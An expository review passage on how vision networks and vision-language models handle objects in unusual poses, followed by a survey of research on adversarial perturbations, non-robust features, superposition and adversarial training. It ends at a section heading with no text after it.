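Turning an object changes its outline in the image but not its three-dimensional shape. Recognising an object in many poses therefore tests shape constancy more directly than recognising the cue conflict images, which change an object's texture but not the angle of view. Networks trained on ImageNet did very badly on early tests of this kind. Later networks have done better, but most still fall well short of people.

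### Searching for poses that fail

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to show networks the same object in any position. They bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic: 20 vehicles and 10 street items such as a traffic light. They drew each on a plain grey background. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, named the objects correctly 83% of the time from 36 ordinary views, so the artificial look of the pictures wasn't a serious obstacle.

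The researchers then gave each object random rotations and positions. Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of the pictures correctly for the median object. It recognised a school bus from the front, for example, but not when the bus had flipped over.

That figure exaggerates the effect of rotation because the random poses also varied the object's distance. The correct answers came mostly from poses near the camera, where the object fills more of the picture. People were also not tested on the same pictures, some of which may have been hard for anyone.

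In a second test, the researchers separated the causes by starting from poses the network had named correctly and changing one parameter at a time. Random turns about a single axis produced errors in 69% to 83% of cases, depending on the axis, and random sideways shifts did so in 42%. Sometimes a turn of about 8 degrees was enough to cause an error. The network was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side, so the change of view seems to have caused many of the errors.

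The researchers could also search for a pose that would produce a particular wrong answer. If *R*(*w*) is the picture of an object in pose *w*, and *fₜ* is the network's score for a wrong category *t*, the search looks for

*w*\* = arg max *fₜ*(*R*(*w*)).

The program nudges each rotation and position, measures how the score changes, and adjusts the pose in the direction that raises the score. This method produced the chosen wrong answer in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search.

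AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of them. This is weak evidence that the networks share particular errors, because AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses anyway. ResNet-50's wrong labels are stronger evidence, because 28% of them matched Inception-v3's even though there were 1,000 possible categories.

### Photographs from people's homes

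For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in unusual poses in their own homes. Each worker's phone showed a box turning into the required position, and the worker matched the object to the box. The instructions randomly combined one of 50 rotations with one of three camera angles and one of four kinds of room. After checking, the researchers kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object.

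ImageNet also includes 113 of these kinds. On those, six networks released between 2012 and 2018 were 40% to 45% less accurate than on ImageNet. The overall drop doesn't measure the effect of pose alone, since the room and the camera angle changed too.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) raises another objection, that ImageNet networks learn mainly from pictures of single objects and so may fail on ObjectNet just because its photographs show whole scenes. On this view, a fairer test would isolate the object first. The objection has some merit, but ObjectNet's objects are mostly near the centre, seldom hidden, and often on fairly uncluttered backgrounds.

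### Which turns are hardest

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks on 27,540 pictures of 17 objects. They kept each object's size constant and rotated it about one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% from its level on pictures within 10 degrees of upright. The drop ranged from 14.5% for Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, to 45.5%.

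The amount of training data mattered most, although a smaller version of Noisy Student gained much less from the same pictures. It made little difference whether a network was convolutional or a transformer, or whether it was trained with labels.

Most networks recognized objects slightly better when they were rotated within the plane of the picture, like a hand on a clock, than when they were rotated in depth. Every network did worst with depth rotations of around 90 degrees. One likely reason is that a quarter turn can point a long object straight at the camera and hide most of its length, while a half turn often produces an outline similar to the original, reversed or upside down. Noisy Student's errors at 90 degrees included mistaking a tank for a shield and a cannon for a harp.

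The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a turned object, while the best ones did better when the background turned with it. On some tests, the best networks did better still with no natural background. Abbas and Deny infer that familiar upright scenery helped the weaker networks, whereas the mismatch between object and scenery made the stronger ones perform worse.

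Combining changes lowered accuracy further. Turning objects about three axes and also resizing them reduced accuracy by between 24.5% and 78.2%. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on turned objects by the accuracy on resized ones predicted the combined result well. For example, a network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 90% of resized ones should be right on about 72% when both change.

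Real footage was easier for the networks. On frames from videos people filmed while walking around objects, accuracy averaged only 5.2% lower than on a standard set of ordinary views, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly equally well on both. These views were probably much less unusual than the synthetic ones, since people who walk around a bicycle rarely film it from underneath.

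### People with and without time to look

None of these experiments compared networks directly with people. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did so in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 51 objects. They drew each object in 180 random rotations and gave the pictures to the network Noisy Student. For each object, they chose one rotated picture that the network named correctly and one that it misnamed. It named six of the objects correctly in every rotation, so the final set had 51 upright pictures and 96 rotated ones.

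Each of the 24 participants chose between two names, the right one and a wrong one that Noisy Student had favoured. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering coloured noise. All of them then saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The researchers also tested five vision networks, excluding Noisy Student, and seven vision-language models.

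| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, an image-text matcher | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an observer who recognised only 34% of the objects and guessed the rest would match the networks' 67.1%.

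Nearly half the rotated pictures chosen for the test had already fooled a network, which put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues therefore reported results on those pictures separately from the rest. The five networks averaged 80.0% on pictures that Noisy Student had named correctly and 54.2% on the others. People with unlimited time were almost perfect on both groups, so they did better than the networks even on pictures chosen because a network had succeeded on them.

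The size of the gap is less certain. According to the researchers, Noisy Student fails on about 14.5% of random poses, compared with 47% of the rotated pictures in this test. Weighting the two groups to match random poses would raise the five networks' average to about 76%.

Two controls help isolate rotation as the cause. Every object appeared without a background, whether upright or rotated, so scenery couldn't affect recognition. The five networks also scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees, which shows that they could recognize objects in computer-drawn pictures.

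The effect of viewing time suggests that people don't recognise every pose in a single quick step. Signals travel mostly forward through the visual system for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, after which later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. The noise may have interrupted this feedback in the 40-millisecond condition. People may also have needed more time to gather evidence or, with no limit, to look at different parts of the object. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The five vision networks process every picture in a fixed number of steps, so a longer look would not have helped them.

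This also qualifies earlier claims that networks had nearly caught up with people at recognizing altered images. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, people saw each picture for about 200 milliseconds, which is perhaps long enough to recognize a blurred or noisy image but may not be long enough to recognize an upturned chair.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the networks, which might suggest that the networks resemble the first moments of human vision. To check this, Ollikka and colleagues used error consistency, which measures how much two observers' mistakes coincide beyond chance.

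Suppose a network is right on 67% of the rotated pictures and a hurried person on 70%. They would agree on 56.8% of the pictures by chance. If they actually agreed on 70%, their error consistency would be about 0.31.

The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with the errors of people who saw the pictures briefly. The pictures that Noisy Student had misclassified were also much harder for the other networks, but not significantly harder for people, even when they saw them for only 40 milliseconds.

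Both results have limits. Pictures chosen because one network got them right or wrong will include easy and hard cases for similar networks too, which probably increases the measured consistency among them. People's errors at 40 milliseconds were also rather unpredictable, which limits how closely any other observer could agree with them. Still, pictures chosen to fool one network were not harder for people, as they should have been if the networks were good models of a hurried person.

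Some individual errors suggest what the difference might be. The networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches, while most people used its overall structure and identified it correctly. Hurried people had trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade's, but the networks identified it, possibly by the pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely on structure and networks on detail. This fits earlier findings about local features, but it rests on a few examples chosen after the fact. Testing it would require changing the objects' textures separately from their shapes.

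### The chat models of 2024

The vision-language models varied much more than the vision networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people who had unlimited time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6%, but Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, which is below chance. Any answer outside the two options counted as wrong, so a model could do worse than guessing.

Gemini may have succeeded because a chat model receives the two names along with the picture, so it can check which one fits, as a person can. It may also have learned from more pictures of rotated objects, or even from pictures of the test objects themselves, since the three-dimensional models were available online. Ollikka and colleagues could not decide between these explanations because so little is known about how Google trained the model.

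Although these models date from 2024, Gemini's result already shows that artificial networks aren't inherently poor at recognizing rotated objects, but it doesn't show how Gemini succeeded.

### Naming an object and judging its pose

Recognising a chair in any pose is different from knowing which way the chair is facing. A classifier is trained to give the chair the same label in every pose, which rewards it for ignoring pose. Several 2026 studies have tested whether newer models, and the image encoders inside them, represent pose anyway.

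The kind of rotation a study uses matters. Turning a photograph by 30 degrees turns every line in it by 30 degrees, so an observer could measure the angle from the image alone. The angle is harder to judge when a chair turns on its base, because the seat narrows in the picture, one leg hides another, and the observer has to relate these changes to the chair's three-dimensional shape.

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, studied the first kind. They rotated pictures, or objects within them, in one-degree steps and trained a linear readout to predict the angle from an image encoder's output. Its average error was below 3 degrees for all four models tested. But when the researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision how far a picture of a dog had been rotated, it answered "90 degrees" for 149 of 180 pictures, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for 142.

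The language part of each model evidently failed to use information that its encoder supplied. But the readout did not have to learn much about objects. The researchers trained a separate readout for each picture, using 80% of the angles, and tested it on the rest, so most test pictures differed by only a degree or two from a training picture of the same scene. Turning the background behind an object made the predictions almost random, which suggests that the readout had learned how one particular picture changes and could not isolate the object's orientation. A readout trained on the raw pixels might also do well, and would be a useful comparison.

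Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, studied the second kind, using photographs of 73 products on a turntable. Twelve vision-language models saw two views of a product and answered questions about the rotation between them:

| Question | People | GPT-5.4 | Average of 12 models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the object turn? | 100% | 97.9% | 87.8% | 50% |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 88.9% | 53.1% | 40.5% | 33.3% |

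Detecting a turn is easy because any visible difference between the two photographs reveals it. Judging the size of the turn is harder, and most models did little better than chance. Three models that the researchers examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time when asked for an exact angle. They did so even without the pictures, so the preference for these angles comes largely from language.

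Wang and colleagues also trained linear probes on three of the smaller models and tested them only on objects absent from the probes' training data, which is a stricter test than predicting new angles of the same picture. When classifying turns as small, medium or large, probes of the image encoders scored between 28 and 30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With three possible answers, this means they were right about 52% to 53% of the time, which is better than the same models' own answers but far below people. The encoders contain some information about rotation in depth that carries over to new objects, though much less than one might expect from the 3-degree figure for flat rotation. Even these scores may partly reflect how different the two photographs look, since a larger turn often changes more of the picture.

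*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols et al., 2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of questions, such as which way an object faces and whether two objects face the same way. The best average was 54.2% on coarse questions and 45.0% on precise ones. In a smaller comparison with three answer options, experts scored about 20 percentage points higher than the best commercial model. Models did better on people and animals than on furniture and containers, perhaps because a face makes the front easy to identify. Training a small model on similar questions raised its scores by 37 to 43 points, so at least part of the weakness comes from a lack of relevant training.

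Specialised training can introduce its own assumptions. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) describes a model built to estimate orientation in three dimensions. Rotating the input picture by 90 degrees raised the model's error in finding the object's vertical axis to about 84 degrees, but rotating it by 180 degrees left the estimate of that axis mostly intact. The model had apparently learned that the top of a picture is up in the world. Human vision also depends on assumptions that usually hold, so the model could still be representing the scene, within a narrow range of camera positions, despite this error.

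*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested another ability, predicting how something would look after a rotation. It used strings of characters that become other readable strings when turned upside down, as 6 becomes 9. Most of the nine models could read both versions almost perfectly, but when they saw only the first and had to predict the second, the best model was right 6.1% of the time. Models also failed when they received the string as typed text, so the difficulty isn't specifically visual. The result is better evidence of poor reasoning about rotation than of poor perception.

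These findings alone are weak evidence against shape constancy. A network could recognise the chair's solid shape from every side without being able to estimate its angle, much as people often see an object clearly without knowing its orientation in degrees. An accurate estimate of the angle also would not prove that the network recognises the shape as the same from every side.

### Stored views or a constancy

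A network could recognise objects in many poses in two ways. It might recover something about an object's solid shape that stays the same as the object turns, or it might learn many views separately and link each to the same label. With enough views and some tolerance for small differences, the second method would work almost as well as the first on familiar objects.

If views 20 degrees apart are close enough, covering every pose of an object would take roughly 1,850 views, from about 100 camera directions with 18 steps of camera roll at each. ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per category, mostly of different objects in ordinary positions. A network that stored views would therefore have large gaps after training on ImageNet, and fewer after training on hundreds of millions of pictures. Abbas and Deny found this pattern, but more varied data should also help a network learn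 genuine constancy, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether a network has stored views or learned constancy.

Noisy Student's training included images rotated within the plane, and the network became very robust to rotation of the whole image. It remained less robust to rotating an object in depth or against an upright background. The network seems to have learned to tolerate the kind of rotation used in training, rather than learning more generally how an object's appearance changes when it rotates.

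The most direct evidence for stored views comes from a retraining experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, who added random poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training images. The network's error on new random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. But it still misnamed 89.2% of the poses of seven other objects from the same categories, such as a different model of a vehicle it had trained on.

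AlexNet had therefore learned to recognise particular objects from all sides, but not other objects of the same kind. But the extra training used only one object per category, so it did little to make the network learn more than that object's details. AlexNet was also an old network by then. The same experiment with thousands of objects and a modern network could give a different result.

Unlike networks, people recognise an object much more easily in other poses after seeing it in one. Ollikka and colleagues note that this transfer makes it hard to test one person on several poses of the same object, and suggest using artificial objects instead.

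Artificial objects would also help to distinguish stored views from constancy in networks. An experimenter could design irregular solids unlike anything in a network's training pictures, all in the same grey material. The experimenter would show the network one solid from a few nearby angles, then test whether it could pick out that solid from similar ones at more distant angles. An ordinary classifier has no label for a new solid, so the experimenter could compare its internal responses across the pictures or give it a few labelled examples.

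If the network relies on stored views, its accuracy should fall as the solid turns away from the views it was trained on, even while the distinctive parts remain visible. If it recovers the solid's shape, it should keep succeeding until the turn hides those parts. People would need to take the same test, because some shapes are ambiguous to anyone from certain angles.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) ran a simpler test using characters, some from little-known scripts. It showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the true matches in a collection of 50 handwritten scripts, but only 53% for printed English letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 55% and 79%, respectively. The models often missed real matches but rarely accepted false ones, so they weren't simply guessing. The characters were flat and the rotations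 never exceeded 90 degrees, so the task required no knowledge of solid shape.

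## Adversarial perturbations and the non-robust features experiment

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a network's answer while the image looks the same to a person. Research on these perturbations in deep networks began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They made AlexNet label a series of pictures as ostriches, though it had recognised the originals correctly, with changes that averaged less than two of the 255 brightness steps between black and white.

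Random noise has no such effect. On handwritten digits, noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while computed perturbations about a sixteenth as large fooled the network they targeted every time. Perturbations computed for one network also made a smaller one misclassify 20.3% of the digits, though somewhat stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some even fooled networks trained on entirely different pictures, which suggests that they aren't just accidents of one network's training.

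### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each value by at most *ε*, the best strategy is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

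*ε* × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the mean size of the weights and *n* is the number of inputs.

A colour picture 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Suppose a linear score measures the lead of "cat" over "dog", its weights have a mean size of 0.01, and each input value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by one brightness step, or 1/255. Changing one value shifts the score by about 0.00004 on average, but changing them all in the direction that favours "dog" shifts it by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. This is enough to change the answer if "cat" was ahead by 3.

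Random noise mostly cancels, because about half of its changes raise the score and the other half lower it. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, randomly raising or lowering each value by one step typically shifts the score by 0.01/255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. The computed perturbation shifts it nearly 400 times as much.

One can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect a deep network's error, even though the network isn't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel's value by *ε* in whichever direction increased the error. A single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The step was a quarter of the range from black to white, so it was easy to see, but people could still read the digits. Later experiments usually take many smaller steps and keep the total change within a limit.

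The linear explanation is incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides a network's input space into regions where the network behaves linearly. The path from a normal image to its perturbed version crossed more of these regions than a path in a random direction did, whereas the linear explanation predicts that both images lie in the same region. The arithmetic still shows how tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't explain which image patterns the weights respond to, or why separately trained networks respond to similar ones.

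### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that perturbations change patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two categories, the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

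E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still does so under the worst allowed perturbation *δ* of each image:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative, because a perturbation can then turn it into evidence for the wrong category.

Suppose one feature averages 0.8 and a perturbation can lower it by at most 0.3. Its worst case is 0.5, so it is robust. Another feature averages 0.4, but a perturbation can lower it by 1.0, to −0.6, so it is non-robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, since both help predict the labels of unaltered pictures.

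The definition of non-robust features is so permissive that every data set has some. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on images that never occur. The evidence that non-robust features are important therefore comes from two experiments, not from the definition.

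### A training set meant to hold only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. To make a "robust" version, they started with an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on perturbed images with their correct labels. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced similar activations to the original in the network's last internal layer. They gave the adjusted picture the original's label. Since the random picture had nothing to do with that label, only the features used by the robust network should have predicted it.

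They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. The table shows its accuracy on the original test pictures, with and without perturbations. The perturbation limits are on the square root of the summed squared changes. A total of 0.5, spread evenly over the picture, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps.

| Training | No perturbation | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
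| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on a control set made with a non-robust network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures made the network considerably more robust, so its vulnerability depended at least partly on the data.

The robust set did not fully exclude non-robust features, though. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with stronger perturbations of up to 8/255 per value. Accuracy under these perturbations was 61.6% after adversarial training but 2.0% after ordinary training on the robust set. Most of the successful perturbations also affected similar networks, and they take this as a sign that the network had learned non-robust features again. They argue that a robust feature can itself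 consist of many non-robust ones, so a data set can't force a network to use only the robust combination.

### Pictures that look mislabelled

The better-known experiment reversed this approach by using pictures whose visible content did not match their labels. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target category for each training picture, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the picture as that category, and relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a deer to people might become a training example of a dog.

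In one version, the researchers chose the target labels at random. In the other, they gave each category the label of the next one on the list, so deer were labelled "dog" and dogs were labelled "frog". They then trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested the networks on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
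| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests and obtained similar figures, 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, compared with the 10% that guessing would give.

The fixed version shows most clearly that the perturbations must carry predictive patterns. In its training set, every picture labelled "dog" was a picture of a deer with a perturbation towards "dog", and every picture of a dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned only from the visible content would therefore label an ordinary dog "frog". If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network might learn to detect them, but that wouldn't help it classify ordinary photographs, which wouldn't contain them. Yet the new network labelled many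 ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the perturbations towards "dog" some pattern that also occurs in ordinary photographs of dogs. The experiment doesn't show whether that pattern belongs to the dogs themselves or only to pictures of them.

This would also explain why perturbations transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

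### Other ways to learn from wrong labels

The result with random targets is partly due to robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by only 0.1. The feature is robust because the shift never changes its sign. But when the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, so shifting it by 0.1 towards each new label creates a weak correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone and reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-target pictures, but only 6.81% from the fixed-target pictures, which is worse than guessing. With fixed targets, the robust features are strongly associated with the wrong label, so they can't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

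Wallace (2019) objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10 and collected the 18,768 training pictures that it misclassified. Then he trained a new network on only those pictures, unaltered, with the first network's wrong answers as labels. The new network classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so training on them is an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

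*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that something like distillation occurs but argues that this supports the original view. If the first network has learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, it may call a horse on grass a frog, and the new network can learn the same useful association from that mistake. The copied association helps on ordinary photographs only if it was predictive in the first place. The argument seems right. Wallace's experiment makes the original result less surprising, but his mislabelled pictures could contain visible clues to their labels, such as the grass. In the fixed-target pictures, the visible clues pointed to the wrong category.

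The patterns may still be useful for little besides predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features helped much less when networks learned without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Robust features remained useful across these tasks. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their findings don't conflict with the relabelling experiment, which tested only whether the patterns predict labels.

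### Faults of a single network

Some perturbations contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran computed perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still gave the right answer. These perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard perturbations of the same size fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

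Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment. A network trained on pictures with standard perturbations classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, while one trained on pictures with his special perturbations classified 2.5% correctly. The second network gave the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, on 75.9% of photographs, so it had learned from the visible content. His perturbations exploited faults, or bugs, in one network, and the new network learned nothing about the categories from them.

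Adversarial examples can arise even when the data have no fragile patterns. Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 (black) to +1 (white), and a simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9. After the network memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could reverse its answer on almost every test image.

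Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all perturbations work through useful features. They claim that repairing faults won't be enough as long as networks also rely on fragile but predictive patterns. Nakkiran's result strengthens the link they proposed between transfer and useful features, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is in standard attacks. They trained four more networks of the same type from different random starting points and compared their average output for a picture before and after the perturbation. They scaled the difference so that a score of 1 is the typical difference between two ordinary pictures from the two categories involved. A score near 0 means the perturbation exploited a fault in the attacked network. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained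 normally on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack | Successful perturbations scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest perturbations mostly exploited faults, while larger ones nearly always changed something that the other networks also used. The proportions of faults and features also depend on the attack method, since Nakkiran found many faults at 8/255 by searching for them. A fault could also be scored as a feature if all five networks shared it, which is possible when they have the same architecture and training data.

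A comparison of training methods gives better evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct, because one method removed many of the faults without making the features more robust. That method, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains a network so that its error stays low even when its weights change slightly. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it reduced the share of perturbations scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

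A single perturbation may also combine the two. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several networks brought out shapes such as a frog. Averaging would cancel patterns specific to one network and keep those the networks share.

### Features that share directions

Another account concerns how networks store features. A layer's activity can be treated as a list of numbers, with each feature represented by a direction in the space of possible lists. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If the network needs more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If **v**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, of length 1, and *a*ᵢ is how active it is, the reading for feature *j* is

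*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ), summed over all the other features.

Interference is the total that other active features add to a feature's reading because their directions overlap with its own. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 50 unrelated features. If an ordinary picture activates three of them at strength 1, they add 0.3 to the "cat" reading, which may be too little to matter. A perturbation that raises all 50 by 0.4 adds 2 to the reading. These small effects add up as they do in the linear classifier, but over internal features instead of pixels.

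Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then recovered them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet-18, a real vision network, they could vary only the robustness and had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained a second network to reconstruct each layer's activity from a small number of features, and the reconstructions were more accurate for robust networks. That is consistent with less superposition, but the activity of robust networks might also be easier to reconstruct because it is simpler in some other way.

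In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) could predict the perturbations themselves. In their toy networks, the overlaps between categories determined the best attack, and a standard search found perturbations that closely matched it. When the layer had enough dimensions to keep every category separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Transfer of attacks between networks ranged from 5% to 98%, depending on how far correlations in the training data forced the networks to arrange their features alike.

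The prediction was less successful in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten categories, the overlaps predicted how a perturbation would affect the other categories, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Interference in earlier layers might explain some of those attacks, but the researchers conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

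The superposition and non-robust features accounts are compatible, since the first describes how a network stores patterns and the second describes which patterns in the data predict the label. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training removes non-robust features from a network, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap between them. In his toy network of 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training removed exactly the weak ones. But he had defined the weak features as the non-robust ones, and the network's task was to reconstruct its input. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training discards weak features in this setting, and it may or may not affect a real classifier in the same way.

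The accounts differ over the mislabelled pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations teach a new network because they contain interfering combinations of useful features. On this view, a perturbation towards "dog" might activate the network's representation of dogs through overlaps, without containing anything typical of photographs of dogs. That could work only if the new network, which starts from random connections, develops similar overlaps as it learns. This is possible, because Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data can force networks into similar arrangements. However, they did not run the relabelling experiment, so there is still more direct support for the simpler explanation that the perturbations contain patterns found in ordinary photographs.

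The evidence rules out only the extreme positions, that adversarial perturbations work entirely through faults in the network or entirely through useful features. Faults alone can't explain what networks learn from the fixed-target pictures. Some perturbations also fool one network while other networks learn nothing from them, which useful features can't explain.

### What adversarial training costs and gains

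Adversarial training remains the most effective remedy in these experiments. Instead of minimising the error on each training picture, it minimises the error on the worst perturbed version that the program can find:

minimise E[max over *δ* of error(*x* + *δ*, *y*)].

The program has to search for a new perturbation each time the network changes. Ilyas and colleagues used seven steps per search, which makes training take roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise was no substitute for these perturbations. Adversarial training reduced their digit network's error on perturbed pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%, but with random noise of the same size the error was still 86% to 90%.

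Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Crawford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced that accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%, while raising accuracy under perturbations of 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%. If non-robust features help to predict labels, a network that stops using them should lose some accuracy. But on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered pictures from 0.94% to 0.84%.

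The protection is also limited. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the previous one, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.2%. Ilyas and colleagues describe the training as building in a human preference about which image differences should matter. The engineer expresses this preference by choosing the allowed perturbations, and a network that withstands those may still fail on a blurred photograph or a rotated chair.

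Most of these experiments used small networks and pictures 32 pixels wide, so their exact figures may not apply to the large models of 2026. Adversarial training does work on a much larger scale. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) examines AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two image encoders trained adversarially on captioned pictures from the web and then on ImageNet. Both kept a strong ability to classify pictures from text descriptions without further training, much as CLIP does. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone never learn to connect pictures with text, which makes them harder to use in a chat model. Robust training and language training can therefore be combined, but the ability to match pictures with text is not a measure of robustness. These results don't show how easily a small perturbation could mislead a chat model built on such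 an encoder, or one built without adversarial training.

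## Whether non-robust features are properties of scenes

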